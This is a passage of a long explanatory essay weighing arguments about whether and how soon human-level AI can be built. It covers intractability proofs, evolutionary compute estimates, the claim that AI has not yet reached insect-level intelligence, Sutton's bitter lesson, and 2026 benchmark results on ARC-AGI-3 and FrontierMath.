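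If AI-by-Learning means learning from any such data, the proof is valid but shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks computers can already do. The argument doesn't depend on any fact about people, so someone could replace "human-like AI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, and conclude that this is intractable too, even though a neural network learned to do it in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

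Real data has structure that a learning method can use. Chess players' moves follow the rules, and photographs contain edges and objects. The 2012 network was built to detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs well. Researchers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias. Nobody knows whether a good enough inductive bias exists for human behaviour as a whole, but the proof doesn't rule one out.

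Someone could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody could learn to predict. For example, a spy who encrypts a message with a secret random key produces text that looks like noise. Guerzhoy replies that failing to predict the spy's output isn't interesting, because no human could predict it either. People also do long calculations on paper, and these become easier to learn if the records include their working.

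Guerzhoy's objection invalidates the claimed proof that human-level AI is out of reach. It doesn't show that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he doesn't claim that it does.

### Hard in the worst case, easy in many others

Guerzhoy compares the error to a mistake someone might make about satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Suppose a host is choosing dinner guests. Ruth or Sam must come, Sam won't come without Tess, and Tess and Umar can't both come. If the host leaves out Ruth, Sam must come, so Tess must too, and Umar can't. Because each condition involves only two people, one decision forces the next, and the host quickly finds either a guest list or a contradiction.

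Conditions that involve three people are much harder. If Ruth, Sam or Tess must bring a car, leaving out Ruth doesn't determine which of the others will bring one, so the host may have to guess. With 100 guests there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, and no known method is fast for every set of conditions.

SAT is therefore intractable in general, if the usual assumption about NP-hard problems is right. Yet engineers routinely use SAT programs to check chip designs with hundreds of thousands of variables, because the conditions in a chip design have structure that the programs can use. A standard SAT program can still get stuck on whether 20 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 19 holes, even though the problem has just 380 variables and a child can see the answer. A proof about the worst case doesn't establish whether learning to behave like a person is practical, as checking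 chip designs is, or impractical, as the pigeon problem is for a standard SAT program.

The performance of today's AI is some evidence that it is at least partly like the chip. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that current systems fail even their low standard, and they cite tests in which AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't. But those tests don't show that the systems do no better than guessing. If someone asks a language model when to leave for the airport and it replies with a relevant, grammatical sentence, it has done far better than picking letters at random. One system can't refute a theorem about how the work grows as situations get longer, but its performance makes it hard to believe that training on human data has achieved nothing by the theorem's standard.

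### Would the theorem apply to a copied brain?

Even a sound version of the theorem would leave other routes to human-level AI open. The theorem is about imitating people, while human-level AI only has to be able to do what people can do. A chess program can play chess without imitating people, even choosing moves no human would consider. Programmers can also train a system by rewarding it for winning games or finding correct proofs, without showing it what a person would have done.

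Brain emulation is even further from Ingenia's problem. The only information Ingenia receives is a list of situations and behaviours, while a team emulating a brain would also have a scan of the thing that produces the behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues write that Ingenia can use any means to produce the AI, but it has no scan to copy from. Having one can make the task vastly easier, as it does with the scrambling procedures called cryptographic hash functions. These are practically impossible to work out from examples of their inputs and outputs, but anyone who has the code can copy one in a second.

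The team might still face a learning problem, because a connectome leaves out much of what determines the strength of each synapse. If they estimated the missing values from recordings of brain activity, they would be learning from data, though the wiring map would narrow the search. The theorem gives no reason to think that this smaller problem is intractable. Emulation may be out of reach because of the scanning or the cost, but those obstacles are separate from the theorem.

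### Natural selection as evidence

According to the evolutionary argument, natural selection produced human brains without brain scans or records of human behaviour, so engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence without them too. Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both hold this view.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of this argument. In one, evolution's success shows that designs for intelligence can't be very hard to find, so clever people will probably find one by some method. In the other, engineers copy evolution's method by simulating natural selection on fast computers. Both versions assume that human intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard to evolve.

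Human existence may be no evidence for that assumption, although it seems to be, because of an observation selection effect. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In a large enough universe it would still evolve somewhere, and everyone who wondered about the odds would live on a planet where it had. Similarly, a journalist who interviewed only lottery winners couldn't work out the odds of winning from the fact that everyone interviewed had won.

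How much the effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in probability. In an example that Shulman and Bostrom use, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Someone who knows this finds that they are in room 7. They could reason in one of two ways:

- Under the self-sampling assumption, they treat themselves as a random pick from everyone who exists. Heads would certainly have put them in one of the first ten rooms, while tails had only a 1% chance of doing so. They should think heads is 100 times as likely as tails.
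- The self-indication assumption adds that existing at all is evidence for more people. Before seeing the room number, they should think tails is 100 times as likely, because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number then cancels this out, and the odds are even.

Under the self-indication assumption, the evolutionary argument is very strong. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be vastly more observers like us, so our existence strongly favours that possibility. That support would outweigh other evidence pointing the opposite way by a trillion trillion to one. But by the same reasoning, anyone who thought there was even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like themselves exist would have to be certain of it. Many people will take that as a reason to distrust the assumption.

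Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence doesn't show whether intelligence evolves easily, so the evidence has to come from the details of evolution. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved complex learning and tool use separately. The last ancestor humans shared with octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses, so the selection effect doesn't explain why octopuses are clever. Their cleverness suggests that evolution can get from a very simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck. However, all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the lucky step might have come earlier. It might also have come later, since only humans reached human-level intelligence, although Shulman and Bostrom note that humans may have prevented other species from reaching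 it.

The timing of human evolution also provides a clue. Suppose evolution needed several hard steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than the whole time a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all $n$ steps happen in time, the chance that they finish within the first fraction $f$ of the habitable period is

$$f^n$$

If Earth stays habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion years, humans appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period. Of the planets that complete seven hard steps, about 21% would finish this early, compared with about 1% of those that complete twenty. A long series of hard steps is therefore unlikely, and Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one probably occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor.

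But this reasoning limits only the number of hard steps, and a single step could be arbitrarily improbable. Where the hard steps occurred matters more. If the hardest was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it because computers don't need living cells, but if it was the evolution of the neuron, it may be an obstacle for them too. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument retains perhaps moderate support under the self-sampling assumption.

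### How much computation evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. They start with 10¹⁹ living insects and give each one as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵. They multiply by ten to cover other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. They estimate that simulating a billion years of evolution with that many neurons in a single year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The low end seems to be a mistake, because their simplest models need about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, and running 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than real time would take 10³⁴ FLOP/s.

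The researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI. She assumed that about 10¹⁶ seconds had passed since the first neurons, that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and that the average one computed only as much as a roundworm, about 10⁴ FLOP/s:

$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

Cotra's total is close to what Shulman and Bostrom's figures give with their simplest neuron models. Both estimates include only the computation needed to simulate nervous systems, not bodies or surroundings. El Capitan, the top-ranked supercomputer of 2025, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard test, so it would need nearly 2 quadrillion years to do 10⁴¹ FLOP. AI data centres do less precise arithmetic faster, but they would still take far too long.

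Engineers could avoid much of this work. Natural selection often acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems, and the same fatal mutations kept recurring. Selection also took whole lifetimes, while a programmer could test an artificial brain on a few short problems. Shulman and Bostrom say that such shortcuts could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or even 10²⁵, and that they have no good way to choose between these figures. A sceptic could answer that intelligence evolves only in a rich and realistic world, which would take more computation to simulate. Backpropagation already avoids some of evolution's waste, because it calculates how to change every weight instead of relying on chance mutations.

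These estimates also assume that repeating one planet's history would be enough to produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, engineers who repeated Earth's history with different random mutations would almost certainly fail to produce it, and no plausible gain in efficiency would change that. They could still copy a human brain, because evolution has already produced its design.

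## The claim that current AI has not reached the level of an insect

People who say AI has not reached the level of an insect have meant different machines and compared them with insects in different ways. A remark about the speed of supercomputers in 2012 could be out of date even if a remark about robots is still true.

### LeCun's insect, rat and cat

One version of the claim comes from the 2012 World Science Festival in New York, where LeCun spoke alongside the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. A news article about the event, which MIT News lists under MSNBC, is still available in full as Techmailers' *A Rat is Smarter Than Google* (2012). According to the article, LeCun thought that even the most powerful computers were only just approaching an insect in computational ability. This is the reporter's wording, and it is about computing power. When LeCun talked about intelligence, he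 said he would be happy to build "a machine as intelligent as a rat" in his lifetime.

The insect remark is hard to square with LeCun's own figures. To estimate the computing power of a human brain, he took 100 billion neurons, gave each one up to 10,000 connections, and assumed that each connection works up to 1,000 times a second. That makes 10¹⁸ operations a second. The same calculation for a honeybee's million neurons gives

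$$10^{6} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{3} = 10^{13} \text{ operations per second}$$

The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, performed about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If one of LeCun's operations is roughly one FLOP, the K computer already performed about a thousand times as many operations per second as the bee. The reporter may have misunderstood LeCun, or LeCun may have thought that an insect's neurons needed a much more detailed model. LeCun also expected supercomputers to take between 30 and 100 years to reach his figure for the human brain, but the American machine Frontier reached it in 2022.

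By February 2023 LeCun was comparing AI with cats and dogs. He wrote in a post that AI would have to reach their level before it reached human level, and that it was nowhere near theirs (reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, 2024). He gave his reasons a year later in an interview in Dubai. A cat has about 800 million neurons with about 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion in total. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. If a parameter is like a synapse, the largest language models were already the size of a cat's brain, yet LeCun thought a cat was much better at planning and at understanding the physical world. He concluded that AI researchers were missing "something conceptually big".

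The 2012 insect remark was about a shortage of computing power, while the cat argument rests on the assumption that machines are now big enough and still fall short. Language Log objects that a synapse, with the branching cells on either side of it, is far more complicated than a parameter, and that cats can't summarise the news. Its readers added that most of a cat's neurons handle functions such as sight, hearing and movement. That makes the two totals a poor guide to reasoning, but it also supports LeCun's argument, because a cat would do whatever reasoning it does with only a fraction of its brain.

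LeCun says cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason, and the capacity to plan. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* takes this list from his 2024 interview with the Wall Street Journal, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He has since left to run AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative to language models. He therefore has a financial interest in language models falling short, although he was pointing out their shortcomings long before he founded the company.

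LeCun's view has changed little in 2026. In an interview with James Manyika, he said that current AI doesn't come close to nonhuman animals in understanding the physical world or in planning (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). At a lecture in April, he called AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In July, he told a Paris audience that no machine could do what a house cat can (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*). In a September talk, he repeated that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026).

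Some of Yann LeCun's favourite examples don't support the comparison with animals. At Brown he asked where he could find a robot that cleans the house or learns to drive in 20 hours of practice (The Brown Daily Herald, *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown*, 2026). At an earlier conference, covered by TheWrap, he said that AI could pass the bar exam but couldn't learn to load a dishwasher, and that it lacked even a dog's intelligence. These examples show that machines lack some ordinary human skills, but they are weak evidence that machines are less intelligent than a cat or a dog, because cats and dogs can't load a dishwasher either. A better example would be something a cat can do, such as jumping onto a crowded shelf in an unfamiliar kitchen.

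LeCun would agree with Chloe that the delivery robot is a long way from an animal, but he doesn't share her doubts about human-level AI. He told the audience at Brown that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. For the next five years, he hoped at best that researchers might become convinced they were on a good path.

### What bee researchers have compared

Bee researchers have made the insect claim more directly. The neuroengineer Srini Srinivasan bases his version on learning. In Queensland Brain Institute's *The future of AI*, he says that deep learning networks, which are many-layered artificial neural networks, typically need millions of samples to learn something. A bee has about a month to learn everything it needs. Srinivasan says that in its first week it learns to forage, recognise the flowers that provide food, and find its way home. Worker bees usually stay in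 the hive for their first two or three weeks, so he presumably means the first week of foraging. The article is undated, but it describes companies' everyday use of chatbots as still to come, so he was probably talking about the networks of 2022 or earlier.

The computer scientist James Marshall made a broader comparison in a podcast interview released in August 2020 (Stories of Impact, 2020). According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's transcript, he said he had realised that bees, with only a million neurons, were "well in advance of our own abilities in artificial intelligence and robotics". He also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Opteran, which builds AI inspired by bee brains (Fortune, 2022). The same article reports that he thinks a major problem with today's AI is how little its designers have tried to learn from biology.

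The bee neuroscientist Andrew Barron, interviewed with Marshall, made a smaller version of the engineering claim. He said that if researchers could model the bee brain, the model should capture all of the bee's intelligent, independent behaviour, and engineers could then use what they learned from it in robots. Like Ana, Marshall and Barron hold versions of both claims.

The best case for the insect claim compares how bees and language models learn and what they can do. A bee learns quickly from its own experience, without a teacher. It finds flowers it has never seen and flies home in a gusty wind, with a brain that weighs about a milligram. A language model learns from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and by itself it can't cross a room. A critic might answer that a language model has abilities no bee will ever have. Supporters of the claim can accept this and still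 say that the bee's abilities are more basic and harder to build.

### Why seeing and moving might be the hard part

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests and draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes them. Multiplying two six-digit numbers feels harder than picking a key out of a cluttered drawer, but engineers built machines that could do the multiplication many decades earlier.

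Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve the parts of the brain used for seeing and moving, while abstract thought is new and people aren't very good at it. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of AI, added that people are least aware of what their minds do best. A programmer can describe how to do long division but not how to recognise a friend's walk.

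In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks uses the history of evolution to argue for a way of doing AI research. He points out that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects about 450 million years ago, great apes only 18 million years ago, and writing about 5,000 years ago. He infers that language, reason and expert knowledge must be "pretty simple" once a creature can move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to stay alive and reproduce. He therefore argues that researchers should start with complete, simple robots that cope with the real world, and add abilities one layer at a time.

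However, most of the time in Brooks's chronology passed before any animal had a nervous system. If the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, evolution took about 150 million years to go from neurons to insects and another 450 million to reach humans, so insects appeared only a quarter of the way through. Brooks could reply that mammals spent most of the remaining time getting better at seeing and moving, and that reason still came last and quickly. But mammals have been good at both for a very long time, and only one living species writes or does algebra. If reason were simple for any animal that moves and perceives well, more of them would probably have it.

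LeCun gives a more technical reason why the physical world is hard for today's AI. A language model predicts the next word by giving every possible word a probability, which works because the number of words is limited. A video has far too many possible next frames for this. People can predict that a dropped bottle of water will fall and might splash, but not where each droplet will land. A network that tries to predict every pixel produces a blurry average of the possibilities. LeCun wants to train networks to ignore unpredictable details like the droplets and predict only a simplified description of the scene. He hopes this will lead to a "world model", a program that predicts what would happen if a given action were taken in the current state of the world. A machine with a good world model could compare several actions before choosing one.

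He also argues that language models have had the wrong data. According to The Next Web, he puts all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, and says that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through their eyes. The comparison may help explain how children learn, but it doesn't work for insects. A bee sees far less than a child, because it has only a few weeks to look at the world and its eyes have only a few thousand facets each. Much of its skill must therefore come from inherited wiring.

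The biopsychologist Onur Güntürkün, who studies pigeons, crows and crocodiles, says in Güntürkün and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Onur Güntürkün* (2024) that Moravec's paradox might one day prove wrong. He calls physical movement the biggest hurdle, since the computers that won at chess and Go needed a person to move the pieces. But he sees no reason to predict limits to what AI can do, because people have been doing so for 30 years and the limits he mentions all turned out to be wrong.

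### The embodied Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a person exchanges written messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the person can't tell which is which. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues, including LeCun and Jeff Hawkins, think this test leaves out the abilities that people share with other animals. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022; revised in *Nature Communications*, 2023), they propose an embodied Turing test. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. The test differs by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel jump through trees. Zador and colleagues wrote that no AI system was close to passing.

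The test gives the insect claim a definite meaning, but it measures whether a system is indistinguishable from an animal, not whether it is as capable. A robot that found flowers twice as fast as a bee would fail the bee's test, and so would a human. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the test as taking place in a virtual environment, where a programmer sets how unpredictable conditions such as the weather are. A simulated bee might pass there even though a robot running the same program would crash in a real meadow.

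The embodied test covers only behaviour, so an artificial animal could also pass it without being an emulation. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a stricter standard for brain models, which also requires a model's internal activity to match the brain's as closely as one individual's matches another's. The first serious attempt at either test with an insect model may use a fruit fly. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Bing Brunton argues that brains make sense only as part of a body, and that maps of the fly's brain and nerve cord have made it practical to connect a model of its nervous system to a simulated body.

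### Six meanings of "insect-level"

Current AI could fall short of an insect in the sense of LeCun's remark about supercomputers but not in the sense of Srinivasan's remark about learning, or the reverse. Several other comparisons that people make with insects could also have different answers. The claim remains true in a given sense as long as fair attempts at the test for that sense keep failing.

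| Meaning of "insect-level" | What would show that AI has reached it | Does human-level AI need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A computer runs a model of an insect's brain in real time, and the model behaves as the insect does | It needs enough computing power, but nobody knows how much |
| Energy use | A machine does an insect's task equally well on no more energy | No |
| Learning from few examples | A machine learns a task that is new to it in as few attempts as an insect | Yes |
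| Learning rules | After as little training as an insect, a machine applies a rule such as "choose the pattern that matches the last one" to patterns it has never seen | Yes |
| Navigation and body control | A robot moved to a strange place gets home as reliably as an insect, using only its own sensors and computing | Mostly, though people can't fly |
| Surviving alone | A robot lasts as long outdoors as a foraging bee, finding its own energy, without repairs or remote help | Partly, since people rely on one another |

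Computing power and energy use aren't abilities, so they aren't part of insect-level cognition. A car uses more energy than a horse, but that doesn't make it less capable. A failed test of computing power would also be hard to interpret, because the model might behave wrongly even on a fast enough computer if its designers had misunderstood the brain.

The results of the learning tests depend on where we start counting samples. Srinivasan counts all the samples a network needs starting from random weights, but leaves out the bee's evolutionary "pre-training". A trained language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Counting only those examples makes it seem to learn faster than a bee, but counting its whole training makes it seem to learn vastly more slowly. A fairer test would let both start with whatever preparation they have and give them a task new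 to both.

Different machines might also pass different tests. A program might learn rules, a drone might find its way home, and a solar-powered buoy might survive for a year at sea. Each would refute one version of the claim, but a bee learns rules, finds its way home and keeps itself alive with a single brain, and the definition of insect-level cognition requires that combination.

Most of the people quoted here were describing machines that newer ones have replaced. The claim about computing power is the most clearly out of date, since by LeCun's own arithmetic it was doubtful even in 2012. Srinivasan was probably describing networks from before ChatGPT, Marshall was talking about AI and robots from 2020 or earlier, and Zador and colleagues first published their verdict in 2022. They may still be right, but only tests of current machines could show it. LeCun still compares the systems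 of 2026 with cats, or with animals in general, but he limits the comparison to understanding the physical world and planning. An AI could be worse than a cat at both and still be better than a fly.

### From "not yet an insect" to "far from human"

People often cite the insect claim as a reason to think that human-level AI is a long way off. They reason that insects appeared hundreds of millions of years before humans, so if AI hasn't reached the level of an insect, it must still have almost all of the way to go. In a February 2023 post, LeCun argued similarly that AI would have to reach the level of a cat and a dog before that of a human.

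This reasoning depends on machines acquiring abilities in the order that evolution did, which they haven't so far. In his lecture at Brown, LeCun himself listed systems that write code, pass the bar exam and win mathematical olympiads, all without the physical skills of an animal. Moravec's paradox further weakens the inference, although people who make the inference often rely on the paradox too. If machines master adult tests before they can move around like a one-year-old, their clumsiness is a poor guide to how close they are to other human abilities.

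Defenders of the evolutionary order can reply that passing exams only imitates intelligence, and that real intelligence has to grow out of perception and movement. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* gives this some support by suggesting that human-level intelligence probably emerged when evolution put ancient circuits for sensing and moving to new uses. But that is a claim about how brains became intelligent. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal fly, yet aircraft designers didn't have to start with insulation. AI may not have to follow the order in which intelligence evolved either.

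The insect claim does support a weaker conclusion, that human-level AI hasn't arrived. Human-level AI has to do practical tasks as well as intellectual ones, and many practical tasks need skills that insects also have. If no machine can find its way through a cluttered street as well as a bee gets through a hedge, then no machine can do everything a human courier does. How far away human-level AI is depends on how long engineers will take to supply the missing skills. Brooks's argument implies that developing those skills is most of the work. Ben could answer that an AI able to write the robot's software might also help to develop them.

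## The view that AI need not pass through animal intelligence

Ben and Dev both think AI has already overtaken insects, and Dev also expects it to reach human level without help from neuroscience. On their view, a machine can master desk work before it can do what a bee does. However good it was at algebra, a machine would still need to be able to carry a tray across a room to count as human-level AI. But it could learn that last, and engineers could teach it without knowing how a waiter's brain does it.

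### Aeroplanes, birds and rockets

Supporters of this view often compare AI with aeroplanes, which fly faster and further than birds without flapping. The comparison shows that there can be more than one way to do a job, and that engineers can borrow from nature without understanding all of it. In a passage quoted in New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks on compromising about human-level AI* (2022), Brooks points out that birds influenced the Wright brothers in several ways and that aircraft designers still study flying animals. The Wrights noticed that birds twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and they built wings that twisted too, without needing to know how a bird's brain controlled the movement.

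The comparison is less useful for deciding what counts as success. An airliner can't land on a washing line, but this doesn't matter because people wanted it to carry hundreds of passengers across an ocean. The builders of human-level AI can't leave out the inconvenient tasks in the same way.

Brooks's *An Analogy For The State Of AI* uses a different flight analogy. It compares early AI research to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. Aeroplanes transformed war, trade and travel, and he expects today's AI to change the world as much. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. No improvement to an aeroplane will get it there, so someone has to invent the rocket, which works on different principles.

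Brooks admits he held this belief before he found the analogy, so the analogy explains his view but isn't evidence for it. A reader commented on the essay that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas many useful machines can be built between today's AI and a human mind. The reader preferred a comparison with chemistry, where people once thought only a vital force could make the molecules of living things, until chemists learned to make more and more of them. Even if Brooks is right that AI needs a rocket, that is no reason to start with animals, because a rocket is even less like a bird than an aeroplane is.

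### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* from the history of AI that researchers should stop trying to copy human thinking. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of chess. Search succeeded in Go about 20 years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Early computer vision programs searched for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks later outperformed them.

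According to Sutton, AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then stalls, and eventually someone overtakes them with a more general method that uses far more computation. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, he recommends search and learning, the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more computation. He thinks the contents of minds are far too complicated for people to write down, so researchers should write programs that can discover those contents for themselves.

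Sutton's examples are good, but they come from areas where programs can practise without damaging anything or learn from plentiful recordings. A robot learning to wash glasses breaks real ones. People also still make important design choices. Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that most machine learning problems still needed a human to design a suitable network. Sutton's vision example supports Brooks, because the networks Sutton praises use convolution, the inductive bias built into the 2012 image network, and someone who knew about pictures had to think of it.

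The bitter lesson is also compatible with help from neuroscience. Sutton warns against building people's beliefs about how they think into AI. If neuroscientists found out how a brain learns so much from so little experience, engineers could turn the discovery into a general learning method.

Sutton takes animals more seriously than many people who cite his essay. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. He called language a thin veneer on top. A squirrel tries things and learns from what happens, while a language model learns from records of what people said and did, then stops learning when its training ends. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson,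 because they turned huge amounts of computation into ability but depend on a finite supply of human writing. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build machines that keep learning from experience, so Sutton has a commercial interest in this argument. He says that animal learning inspires their work but doesn't constrain it.

Patel objected that people rely on copying more than Sutton allows. An Arctic hunter can't work out alone how to find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely, so young hunters must imitate their elders. Patel also asked why engineers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared human text with fossil fuels, which will run out but weren't a dead end for civilisation. He expects language models to reach human level first and then build successors that learn as Sutton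 wants.

Both men think that machines will eventually learn mainly from experience, but they disagree about whether that ability has to come first. If Patel is right, it may be one of the last abilities AI acquires, even though squirrels have it.

### What deep learning owes to neuroscience

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is the best-known argument that AI has drawn heavily on neuroscience. Demis Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist and co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote it with three colleagues. One of their examples is convolution. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in cats' brains and found that some responded to an edge in one place and others responded to the same edge across a wider area. Designers of early vision networks built layers that worked similarly.

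Another example is DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games. It stored its past experiences and replayed them during training, much as the brain's hippocampus replays recent events while an animal rests. Hassabis and his colleagues also trace reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, partly to research on how animals learn.

Recent progress owes much less to the brain. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, for machine translation. It processes all the words of a passage at once during training, which suits the chips it runs on. Rothschild (2026) adds in *The New Associationism* that current learning algorithms have no known biological implementation.

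But Rothschild argues that faster chips and more data would have achieved little if researchers hadn't first recognised that they could treat language, pictures and games as the same kind of problem. In each, a program makes a guess and receives a correction. Text provides its own corrections, for example, because the next word shows whether the program's prediction was right.

The examples from Hassabis and his colleagues show that facts about brains can help engineers. But each example is a fairly simple idea about one part of the brain, and engineers used these ideas long before anyone had mapped even a fly's brain. This supports Dev's view that AI researchers needn't wait for neuroscientists to finish.

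Neuroscience may still help with remaining problems. When a network learns something new, it can overwrite what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Hassabis and his colleagues describe a remedy that makes important weights harder to change. They based it on evidence that some synapses become more stable after learning. Sutton wants to give every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change with each new example. His remedy is similar, but he presents it as an algorithm rather than a copy of anything in the brain.

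### What the best systems did in 2026

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based video games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. Humans can solve all of the games. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with a person:

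$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

If a person needs 20 actions and the AI needs 40, the AI scores 25%. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean the AI solved 60% of the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score was 0.37%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, beating the previous record of 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These scores come from ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which the model itself must select which notes to carry forward.

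Astra also scored 99.9% in a second set-up that kept its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models took the test under different conditions. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

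The 99.9% score is also informative, because the second set-up gave Astra a better memory but no instructions on how to play. With it, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now defines that baseline as the median among people who finished the level, so about half of them would score below 100%. In March, The Decoder reported a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players.

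Astra may have done well partly because developers had seen this type of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility about Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

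FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of unpublished research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models could search the web and run code, and that the earlier GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of an older version of the set in one attempt. Astra scored 97.6%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which takes the figure from OpenAI's launch tables. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 older problems and their solutions. This is a reason for caution, but it probably doesn't explain Astra's score. Five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved in at least one of two attempts were among the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen.

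Video games also give some idea of how long an AI can work by itself. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed. The game usually takes a person more than 20 hours, and the player has to read dialogue, remember where to go and build up a team. But its rules never change and losing a battle sets the player back only a little, so finishing it is weaker evidence than finishing 20 hours of paid work would be.

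No insect could attempt any of these tests. FrontierMath and FireRed require reading. ARC-AGI-3 has no written instructions, but winning brings no food or safety, so a bee would have no reason to play. An experimenter could offer sugar for good moves, but that would reveal the goal, which players have to discover themselves.

### Why many researchers are not convinced

LeCun's main objection is that language models don't understand the physical world. The ARC-AGI-3 results answer only part of it. Astra worked out the rules of each game and used them to plan. One line of its notes, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", recorded the order in which to move two mechanisms. In his 2026 interview, Sutton said there were no instances in AI of learning a model of the world and then planning with it. Astra seems to be a counterexample, though he could answer that it learned only in its notes and its weights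 never changed. LeCun has a better reply, which is that a few lines of notes can describe the rules of these games because the same action always has the same result, but can't describe what happens when someone drops a bottle of water.

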